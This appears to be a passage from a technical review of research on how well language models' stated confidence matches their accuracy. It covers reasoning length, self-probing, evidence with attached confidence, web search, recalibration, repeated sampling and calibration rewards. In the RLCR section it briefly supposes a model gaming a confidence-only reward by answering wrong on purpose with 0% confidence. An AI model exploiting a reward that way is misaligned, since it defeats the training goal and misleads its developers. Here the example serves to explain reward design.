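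Two other results make the stronger interpretation more plausible. Yoon and colleagues stopped the reasoning at ten percent intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the reasoning went on, while the ordinary models' confidence showed no consistent improvement and sometimes got worse. In a separate test, ordinary models gave better confidence estimates when the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. Some of the fall in ECE comes from a weak baseline, since GLM-4 had scored 0.246 with the main prompt. The other two models improved less.

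However, calibration didn't reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues made the model reason longer by adding "Wait," at the end of its chain of thought.

### Hard factual questions

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable result for one of the same pairs of models. The study compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with distilled models, which learn from reasoning written by a stronger model, and with models also trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning tasks. The table gives the ECE for the 32-billion-parameter versions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions.

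| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | GPQA-Diamond ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Ordinary | 39.4% | 0.411 | 5.3% | 0.623 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Distilled | 62.6% | 0.217 | 7.3% | 0.702 |
| Skywork | Distilled, then RL | 63.6% | 0.174 | 6.8% | 0.624 |

On the science questions, distillation raised accuracy by 23 points and lowered ECE by 19, so better answers could explain the entire drop in ECE. AUROC rose from 0.603 to 0.798, which suggests that discrimination also improved. On SimpleQA, distillation made ECE worse and left AUROC at about 0.61.

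The two studies therefore disagree about whether R1-Distill-Qwen is better calibrated than Qwen2.5 on factual questions, likely in part because the questions differed in difficulty. The models got about 70% of the TriviaQA questions right but less than 10% of those in SimpleQA, where a model that rarely states low confidence will have a large calibration error. Zeng and colleagues also asked for a percentage or a decimal instead of a label, and R1-Distill-Qwen had no advantage in ECE on NonambigQA when it had to state a plain number.

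Qwen2.5 also declined to answer more often, leaving 2,492 questions unanswered across SimpleQA and another factual set, FreshQA, compared with 76 for R1-Distill-Qwen. The ECE covers only attempted questions, so Qwen2.5's score excludes many that were too hard for it. On questions that both models attempted, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was still worse, but by 5 points (0.640 against 0.591) instead of 8.

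Reasoning training doesn't have to harm calibration on such questions. On the factual questions that both of the larger DeepSeek models attempted, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.317 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 had 0.496. R1's accuracy was only 7 points higher, so most of the 18-point difference in ECE must have come from more realistic confidence.

### Longer reasoning in the same model

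Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, concluded that reasoning models are typically overconfident and become more so when they reason longer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets, and found that confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers. This doesn't conflict with Yoon and colleagues' main finding, because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart, and Mei and colleagues didn't test those counterparts.

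Researchers varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini to study the effect of reasoning length. On average, more effort raised accuracy and lowered expected calibration error (ECE). On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5 points between low and high effort. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence rose by about 5 points, roughly half as much as their accuracy. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly improved and ECE rose.

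Much of the evidence for growing overconfidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On those questions, o3-mini's ECE was 7 points higher at high effort than at low effort, and Claude's was 2 points higher. Accuracy is zero on these questions, so ECE equals the mean confidence in wrong answers.

Mean confidence in wrong answers can rise while overall calibration improves. Suppose a model gets 80% of its questions right and raises its confidence in every answer from 73% to 80%. Its ECE rises by 7 points on wrong answers but falls from 7 points to zero on all answers. The subset of wrong answers also leaves out every question that longer reasoning helped the model to solve. The result is a warning that longer reasoning can make a persistent error look more certain, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning worsens calibration overall.

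Recent models also assign high confidence to their wrong answers. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026), the mean confidence of wrong answers was above 91% for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

On the science questions, where models chose how long to reason, Zeng and colleagues found that longer chains went with both lower accuracy and lower confidence, probably because models write more about questions they find hard. ECE stayed fairly stable up to 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that in the smaller models. Zeng and colleagues compared chains across different questions, whereas Mei and colleagues compared different levels of effort on the same questions. Confidence could therefore fall with length in the first study and rise with it in the second without contradiction.

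Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism by which longer reasoning can worsen calibration. In their account, a model commits to an answer in its first few reasoning tokens, and each later token is more likely to support that answer than to contradict it. Confidence grows as the supporting text accumulates, but the answer's correctness doesn't change. The mechanism would apply best to reasoning without backtracking, which is also where Yoon and colleagues found the worst calibration.

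The paper's experiment, however, gives little support to the proposed mechanism. It used 47 trick questions and tested only one model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, at several reasoning lengths. That model's ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, the opposite of what the mechanism predicts. The paper also reports a signed gap above 0.25 at every length. ECE can't be smaller than the absolute signed gap, so the two sets of figures can't both be right if they describe the same answers.

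Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets consistently worsened calibration. But the models they tested had to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, a different task from judging whether their own answers are right. Reasoning models did this correctly 48.7% of the time, while a system that could search for evidence reached 89.3%. More reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, which may also be why it didn't help on SimpleQA.

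Other studies found that longer reasoning helped, or helped up to a point:

- In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues thus found a benefit from the first increase but not from the second. Part of it may come from better answers, which also improve the Brier score.
- *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities by giving a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. More effort generally made the ranges more reliable, but it made little difference for GPT-5.1.
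- On tasks with several correct solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models with long reasoning lowered their confidence as the tasks became more complex. Models with short reasoning stayed confident even as they found a smaller share of the solutions.

### Confidence before and after an answer

Changing the amount of reasoning usually changes the answers. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, avoided this by collecting two confidence numbers for each answer. Before attempting each problem, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of solving it. After they had worked through it step by step, Kale showed them their answer in a final prompt and asked how likely it was to be correct. Accuracy is the same for both numbers, so any change in ECE must come from the confidence.

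| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Math | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Math | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

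On the logic puzzles, showing the models a finished answer lowered GPT-5.4's ECE by 20 points and raised Claude's by 13, both well outside the margins of error. GPT-5.4's AUROC barely changed, so its confidence mostly moved to a more realistic level without becoming better at distinguishing correct answers from errors. On math, Claude's AUROC rose from chance to 0.791, so the finished answer gave it useful information.

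The same step therefore had opposite effects on two 2026 models given the same puzzles, and opposite effects on Claude's ECE for puzzles and math. The comparison is complicated because, as *CALIBER* points out, confidence before thinking concerns whether the model can solve the problem, while confidence afterward concerns a particular answer. Kale also left most model settings at their defaults, so it isn't clear how much hidden reasoning either model did.

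### What a CoT instruction adds

Telling a model to reason seems to add very little when it already does so. Mei and colleagues compared Vanilla, CoT, Multi-Step and Top-K prompts on their four reasoning models. Averaged over the models, accuracy and calibration depended little on the prompt, and neither CoT nor Multi-Step clearly beat Vanilla. Switching from an ordinary language model to a reasoning one can thus remove a difference between two methods instead of reversing it.

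R1-Distill-Qwen checked its answers without being told to, but rarely discussed how sure it was. Yoon and colleagues read 100 of its reasoning chains from before they added an instruction to think about confidence, and only four contained explicit reasoning about the model's own confidence. Even so, removing the added passage about confidence had only a small effect, as the earlier table shows.

Prompts still affect ordinary models, though not always as earlier studies would suggest. Top-K did best in Xiong and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, but in Yoon and colleagues' tests it raised the ECE of all four ordinary models on both factual datasets. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.139 while its AUROC improved from 0.675 to 0.737, so Top-K made its confidence less well calibrated but more useful for finding errors.

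A prompt may help more if it changes what the model reasons about. In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to divide 100% among all the possible answers, with an extra "none of the above" option when they couldn't list every answer. Compared with asking for a single confidence, this lowered GPT-4.1's ECE on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, from 0.564 to 0.290. On MedQA, an easier set, ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.073.

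Dividing a fixed total among answers tends to lower confidence even if the model doesn't judge the answers any better. But AUROC also rose, from 0.551 to 0.656 on MedXpertQA and from 0.679 to 0.812 on MedQA, so confidence became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The request led models to write longer reasoning, while longer and more detailed instructions didn't produce the same benefit. Most of the models in this study weren't trained to reason at length, and a reasoning model that already considers other answers might gain less.

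### What self-probing adds

Mei and colleagues' introspection method resembles self-probing in a new session, except that the model is given the earlier reasoning as well as the answer. They tried three prompts. In the first, they neutrally asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. In the second, they told it to look for flaws, and in the third they gave the same instruction but hid the original confidence.

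The neutral prompt slightly raised average ECE on the three hardest question sets, while the two critical prompts lowered it. Calibration improved for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence of 90–95% nearly doubled. Claude had been the best calibrated to begin with, so it had less overconfidence to remove, but that doesn't explain why its confidence rose. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, so the critical prompts may have lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

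Zeng and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, testing a self-reflection prompt against a CoT prompt on eight models and six question sets. The self-reflection prompt asks for confidence in a second turn of the same dialogue, like Lu and colleagues' version of self-probing. The counts and averages below come from Zeng and colleagues' ECE figures.

| Training | Models | Comparisons in which self-probing had the lower ECE | Average change in ECE |
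|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 15 of 18 | −0.09 |
| Distilled | 2 | 7 of 12 | −0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 4 of 18 | +0.02 |

Self-probing usually beat CoT on the ordinary models and usually lost to it on the models trained with reinforcement learning. Some individual differences are small enough to be chance, particularly on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. But the pattern holds across several question sets, which is good evidence that the ranking of two methods can depend on the language model. The largest losses were on DeepSeek-R1, where switching from CoT to self-probing raised ECE from 0.160 to 0.265 on SuperGPQA and from 0.324 to 0.551 on SimpleQA.

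Differences in overconfidence can explain part of the pattern. The ordinary models had the largest errors on the reasoning tasks, so a method that lowered confidence could help them more. On AIME's competition math problems, for example, self-probing lowered the larger Qwen2.5's ECE from 0.752 to 0.289.

The SimpleQA results don't fit that explanation. The three smaller models, with 14 billion parameters, all got about 5% or 6% of the questions right, so their large ECEs must come almost entirely from overconfidence. Self-probing lowered the ordinary model's ECE from 0.625 to 0.515. The two reasoning models were more overconfident to begin with, but self-probing raised their ECEs, from 0.719 to 0.738 for the distilled model and from 0.705 to 0.734 for DeepCoder, the model with further reinforcement learning.

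## Evidence supplied with its own confidence

Lu and colleagues attribute the prompts' uneven results to overconfidence in language models. Their proposed remedy, DoublyCal, attaches an outside estimate of reliability to each piece of evidence from the knowledge graph. It also serves as a test of their explanation, because if overconfidence is the cause, these estimates should correct the stated confidence and make the results steadier.

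### How the evidence gets its confidence

Lu and colleagues use the example of a question about the name of Snoopy's brother. One piece of evidence, the path "sibling of Snoopy", leads to two candidates, Spike and Belle. Another also requires the sibling to be male, which leaves only Spike.

If a piece of evidence leads to $n$ candidates and $s$ of them are right, its confidence is

$$p^* = \frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

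This formula comes from a Beta-Bernoulli model, which assumes that each candidate is right with some unknown probability. A Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describes beliefs about that probability before any candidates are checked. Lu and colleagues set both parameters to 0.5, which amounts to adding half a right candidate and half a wrong one to the count. The sibling path then gets $(0.5 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.5$, and the path with the constraint gets $(0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75$.

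The plain share of right candidates, $s/n$, would give the second path a score of 100% based on a single candidate. Paths in a knowledge graph often lead to only a few candidates, so the plain share is often exactly 0 or 1. The added half-candidates pull such scores toward 0.5, and their effect shrinks as $n$ grows.

The formula requires the correct answer, which isn't available for a new question. Lu and colleagues therefore train a small language model, the proxy, to predict a useful path and its confidence from the question alone. They first fine-tune Llama2-7B-Chat on training questions paired with paths and their calculated scores. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards it for useful paths and accurate confidence, with 85% of the weight on usefulness. A proxy with 1.7 billion parameters worked about as well.

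For a new question, the proxy writes three paths with a confidence for each, and a program looks up where they lead in the graph. The main model receives the resulting chains of facts, each labeled with its confidence, and answers with Vanilla prompting, CoT or self-probing.

### Removing the confidence from the prompt

The most informative experiment is an ablation, which removes one component to find out what it contributes. GPT-3.5-turbo answered WebQSP questions with Vanilla prompting, with and without the confidence labels on its evidence. Lu and colleagues also tested the proxy alone, treating every entity its paths reached as an answer and the path's confidence as the confidence in that answer. F1 and ECE are in percentage points.

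| What produces the answer | F1, fine-tuned proxy | ECE, fine-tuned proxy | F1, proxy after RL | ECE, proxy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, evidence with confidence | 72.6 | 3.1 | 76.7 | 4.5 |
| Main model, evidence without confidence | 72.5 | 21.2 | 75.8 | 20.6 |
| Proxy alone | 62.5 | 21.2 | 67.8 | 21.3 |

With the fine-tuned proxy, removing the confidence labels left F1 almost unchanged but raised ECE by 18 points, far more than chance would produce. The labels therefore improve calibration.

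The ablation doesn't show that the labels reduce error by removing overconfidence, because Lu and colleagues don't report whether the model was overconfident or underconfident without them. On MetaQA, it appears to have been underconfident, and the labels nearly eliminated the error there too. A roughly correct number in the prompt can fix an error in either direction, so the labels could work even if the overconfidence explanation is wrong.

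Lu and colleagues also tested DoublyCal on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-flash. Average ECE fell from 29.4 to 7.6, and average F1 rose from 45.8 to 76.5. But the models had no evidence in the comparison condition, so these changes combine the effects of adding evidence and adding confidence. The other results separate the two effects only for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its ECE on WebQSP was 27.7 without evidence, 20.6 with evidence from the RL-trained proxy and 4.5 with both evidence and confidence. The confidence labels therefore account for about 16 points of the 23-point drop.

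DoublyCal works less well on CWQ, where its ECE stayed between 17.6 and 23.5. The best framework without evidence confidence scored 27.4 there, so DoublyCal removed only about a third of the error. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe an "order-of-magnitude reduction" across all settings in the paper's appendix. They acknowledge that their fixed form of evidence poorly suits complex questions, such as those that require comparing or aggregating facts. They tested the proxy alone only on WebQSP, so the remaining error on CWQ could come from the proxy's confidence or from how the main model uses it.

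### Whether the ranking becomes steady

With DoublyCal, the three prompts rank almost the same way on both question sets. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Questions | Proxy | Vanilla | CoT | Self-probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Fine-tuned | 3.1 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| WebQSP | After RL | 4.5 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| CWQ | Fine-tuned | 17.9 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| CWQ | After RL | 17.9 | 17.6 | 23.5 |

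Vanilla prompting and CoT differ by at most 0.6 points, and self-probing is worse in all four configurations. It trails by only 2.3 points on WebQSP after RL, which could be chance, but the other three differences are probably real.

This gives Lu and colleagues only limited support, because the four rows come from two versions of one framework and one main model, so they can't show that the ranking would stay the same across backbones. The ranking was also the same on both question sets when GPT-3.5-turbo answered alone, with self-probing last by about 9 points, although the model was most clearly overconfident in that setting. The ranking can therefore stay steady even when a model is overconfident.

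Self-probing raised F1 by 2.6 to 4.0 points in these configurations, so worse answers don't explain its higher ECE. It may have raised confidence, as it seems to do elsewhere, which would hurt calibration once confidence is no longer too low. On WebQSP, it could also have left confidence too low for its more accurate answers. We can't tell which happened without signed gaps between confidence and accuracy.

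### Better self-assessment or borrowed numbers

The proxy was trained on questions with known answers, so its numbers contain information that the main model wouldn't otherwise have. The main model may be better calibrated because it uses those numbers, without being any better at judging its own answers.

One of Lu and colleagues' experiments supports this objection. They changed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which changes the scores that the proxy learns to predict. ECE on WebQSP was 3.1 with both parameters at 0.5, 6.8 with both at 1, and 13.4 with both at 0, where the score is just the share of candidates that are right. F1 varied by less than 3 points. The scores also determine which constraints go into the training data, so the evidence may have changed somewhat too, but the calibration of the final answer clearly depends on how the supplied numbers are calculated.

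Research on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a recently seen number, makes this plausible. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that language models show similar effects in numerical estimates, and that models with low confidence are susceptible even when they are accurate. Lu and colleagues call the evidence confidence an "anchor".

The main model doesn't always copy the numbers, however. In the Martin Luther King Jr. example, the paths to Atlanta and Memphis both had a confidence of 0.8, but the model gave Atlanta 0.8 and Memphis only 0.1. Without the labels, Memphis got 0.2, so in this case the model distinguished the two cities mostly by itself. On the question about George W. Bush's childhood, New Haven had a confidence of 0.8 in the evidence and Connecticut had 0.5, but the model listed only Connecticut, at 0.3.

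The proxy's high ECE when used alone also suggests that the main model contributes to calibration. But the proxy's list of answers was less accurate, with an F1 about 10 points lower, so the two ECEs were measured on different answers. The main model might improve calibration mainly by discarding bad candidates.

Two controls would help settle the matter. The first would shuffle the confidence labels among the pieces of evidence, to test whether the model needs the right number for each piece or only a realistic overall level. The second would use the same training questions to correct the confidence of the model that receives no labels. Lu and colleagues report neither control. They also don't report AUROC, so it isn't known whether the labels make it easier to find wrong answers.

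A proxy may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate models trained to estimate confidence could improve calibration on the kind of task they were trained on, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to code and factual questions. Lu and colleagues trained and tested their proxy on questions from the same sets.

### Retrieved text can raise confidence by itself

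Most retrieval systems give the model text with no confidence attached. Several recent studies suggest that such text can raise the model's stated confidence even when the text doesn't help.

*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question sets. When the models received three Wikipedia passages from an ordinary search system, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search system.

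In a controlled test, two of the models received a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Adding passages that were irrelevant, or related to the topic but uninformative, raised average confidence and lowered AUROC. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer should have made the models less sure, because the evidence was now contradictory, but their confidence stayed about the same. These passages also raised ECE the most, presumably because the models gave more wrong answers.

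The extra text could affect a model's stated confidence by changing its reasoning or by changing how it rates the same reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gives evidence of the second effect. Researchers had a model state its confidence in partial solutions with and without additional context, and its confidence in the same reasoning was higher on average with the context.

This could help explain why confidence seemed to rise with accuracy when SubgraphRAG supplied its long lists of facts for CWQ questions. That is a guess, since Liu and colleagues tested passages of ordinary text on different models.

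Token probabilities have a similar weakness. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) explains that when a search agent copies words from a retrieved page, it gives them a high probability because they are already in its context, whether or not they answer the question.

### Web search and code execution

A tool's effect on confidence seems to depend on whether the tool can reveal a mistake. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search, which supplies evidence, with a code interpreter, which runs a program and returns the result. Qwen2.5-3B answered without a tool, with a prompt to use one, or after reinforcement learning on tool use. The table shows its mean confidence, in percent, on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

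| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1 | 91.3 | 89.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 |

Using search raised confidence in wrong answers, and using code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model may trust its answer more because it has searched. They didn't test this explanation separately, and they made the comparison on only one small model.

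They conclude that search causes severe overconfidence, but the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) may have shrunk. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training, and the trained model's ECE was 0.528. If that model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 96%, which is about 53 points above its accuracy. Without search, a mean confidence near the 88% in the table would imply a gap of about 72 points. Wrong answers became harder to identify from their confidence, but the model was wrong much less often.

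*Look It Up* tested four commercial models with their built-in search on and off, using 783 factual questions they should have been able to answer without searching.

| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | ECE, no search | ECE, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
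| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

ECE rose for every model even though accuracy improved, and the paper attributes this to overconfidence. But at 90.7% accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.093 of GPT-5's ECE of 0.17.

Either some of GPT-5's confidence was too low or the accuracy figure is wrong, and the paper's counts suggest the latter. The paper lists 131 wrong answers among the questions on which GPT-5 searched, but an accuracy of 90.7% allows only about 73 in total. With at least 131 wrong answers, overconfidence could explain nearly all of the ECE. The study is therefore uncertain evidence about the size and direction of the change.

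Calibration error can rise while confidence falls. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) tested models and search products on 289 difficult questions about information on the Chinese web. Turning on search raised DeepSeek-R1's calibration error from 59% to 65% and lowered its accuracy from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell from about 82% to 73%, a smaller drop than in its accuracy. OpenAI's DeepResearch, which searches repeatedly, had the best accuracy (42.9%) and a calibration error of only 9%, so systems that search don't always have large calibration errors.

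The benefit of search also depends on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested models that forecast events and found that search consistently helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics and for science and technology.

Even a badly overconfident search agent can give useful confidence numbers. *BrowseConf* (2025) measured stated confidence on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Among answers given 90–94% confidence, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average above 95%, so the numbers could still help a user decide which questions the agent should retry.

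## Recalibration, repeated sampling and confidence training

If overconfidence is why the ranking of elicitation methods changes between backbones, removing it should remove most of the differences between them. Steering a model's internal components and supplying evidence with its own confidence can both lower ECE, but the studies that tried them don't report AUROC, so it is hard to tell what differences remain. Recalibration is a cleaner test because it changes only the confidence numbers, after the model has answered.

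### Recalibration

Recalibration uses questions with known answers to learn how accurate a model is at each level of stated confidence, then replaces the stated numbers accordingly. It could change the ten answers from the earlier ECE example like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |

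The two lower groups are both right half the time, and setting their confidence to 0.51 and 0.49 preserves their order. ECE falls from 0.25 to $0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.006$, and the Brier score falls from 0.2945 to 0.225. AUROC stays at 0.625. A real test would fit the map on one set of questions and apply it to another, so the improvement would usually be smaller.

A strictly increasing map can't change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences and the map preserves that order, including ties.

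Platt scaling uses a smooth curve, $f(c) = \sigma(ac + b)$, which is strictly increasing whenever $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, so it can map different confidences to the same value, and these ties can change AUROC. In the example, it would map both 0.85 and 0.65 to 0.50.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested two recalibration methods on five open models that answered math questions. Isotonic regression often worked with only 50 labeled examples. But the recalibration maps often transferred unevenly, and one that worked when moved from one model or question set to another could fail in the opposite direction. The study recalibrated token probabilities, but recalibration maps for verbalized confidence also transfer unevenly.

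Suppose that when they state 90% confidence, backbone A is right 60% of the time and backbone B is right 85% of the time. A recalibration map fitted to A turns 90% into 60%. Using that map on B would replace 5 points of overconfidence with 25 points of underconfidence, because B would now report 60% confidence on answers that are right 85% of the time.

Some backbones need their stated confidence raised rather than lowered. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given the results of related experiments. Half the hypotheses were true, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stated probabilities that were too low. Their AUROCs were 0.752 and 0.737, yet their Brier scores were no better than if they had always stated 50%. Platt scaling fixed most of the calibration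 error by raising the probabilities. GPT-3.5-turbo may need both corrections on WebQSP, since it was overconfident when it answered alone and seems to have been underconfident with RoG.

Recalibrating every combination of method and backbone would remove most of the differences in ECE. The reliability term of the Brier score would be close to zero, leaving only uncertainty minus resolution. The methods would then differ in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On GPT-3.5, the methods' ranking by AUROC changed between question sets about as much as their ranking by ECE. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map would not change those AUROC rankings.

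### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling can change how answers rank by confidence because it replaces the stated number with the share of replies that agree. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times with a CoT prompt. The table compares agreement among the five replies with the confidence stated in a single CoT reply.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement |
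|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Working out dates | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Professional law | 0.397 | 0.260 | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 | 0.207 | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.564 | 0.730 |

AUROC rose substantially on GSM8K but barely changed on StrategyQA. One likely reason is that a math problem has many possible wrong answers, so two wrong answers rarely match. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, so any two wrong answers to the same question are identical.

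Generating five replies takes about five times as much compute as generating one. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 replies and found that each extra one helped less than the one before.

They also tried combining agreement with stated confidence, by weighting each reply $\hat{Y}_i$ by its confidence $C_i$:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}\, C_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

On GPT-4 with Top-K prompts, adding stated confidence to sampling raised AUROC on five of six question sets, but on GSM8K it lowered AUROC from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than chance. The average over the six sets didn't change. How much stated confidence adds to sampling therefore also depends on the questions.

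A developer can avoid sampling many replies to each new question by training a model to state, in one reply, the confidence that repeated sampling would give. Cacioli sampled ten replies to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 4B and counted how many were right. He then trained the model to state a matching confidence, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. On new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for a measure based on its token probabilities.

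The trained model almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%, each for about half its answers. It was right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%. Its mean confidence and accuracy were both about 50%, so it was no longer overconfident on average, but its ECE was still about 0.18.

The model's accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training changed its answers as well as its confidence. In a different experiment, Jang, Choi and colleagues found in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* that training on confidence labels alone led a model to write longer replies and check its work when its confidence was low, although none of its training examples showed this behavior.

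Cacioli's first attempt failed because it left out questions that the model usually got wrong. Nearly all the training targets were therefore high, so the model had too few low-confidence examples to learn when to state low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) lets the model learn from its own attempts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared confidence error from the usual reward for correctness. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

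$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model's average reward is highest when $q = p$, meaning that it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the model averages 0.36 by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%.

The reward also has to keep the model from giving wrong answers on purpose. If it contained only the confidence error, a model could get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With RLCR, that strategy earns 0, while a calibrated answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so answers more likely to be right always earn more. This would not hold if the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, because a calibrated answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn about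 −0.07, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets' accuracy | Other sets' ECE | Other sets' AUROC |
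|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the other sets, the correctness reward raised ECE but barely changed accuracy. This is evidence that ordinary reasoning training can worsen overconfidence. RLCR lowered ECE and, unlike recalibration, also raised AUROC.

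The reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. On HotpotQA, prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even without that analysis.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an equivalent reward and lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Assigning every answer a confidence of 35.8%, equal to the trained model's accuracy, would have scored 0.230, so the trained confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

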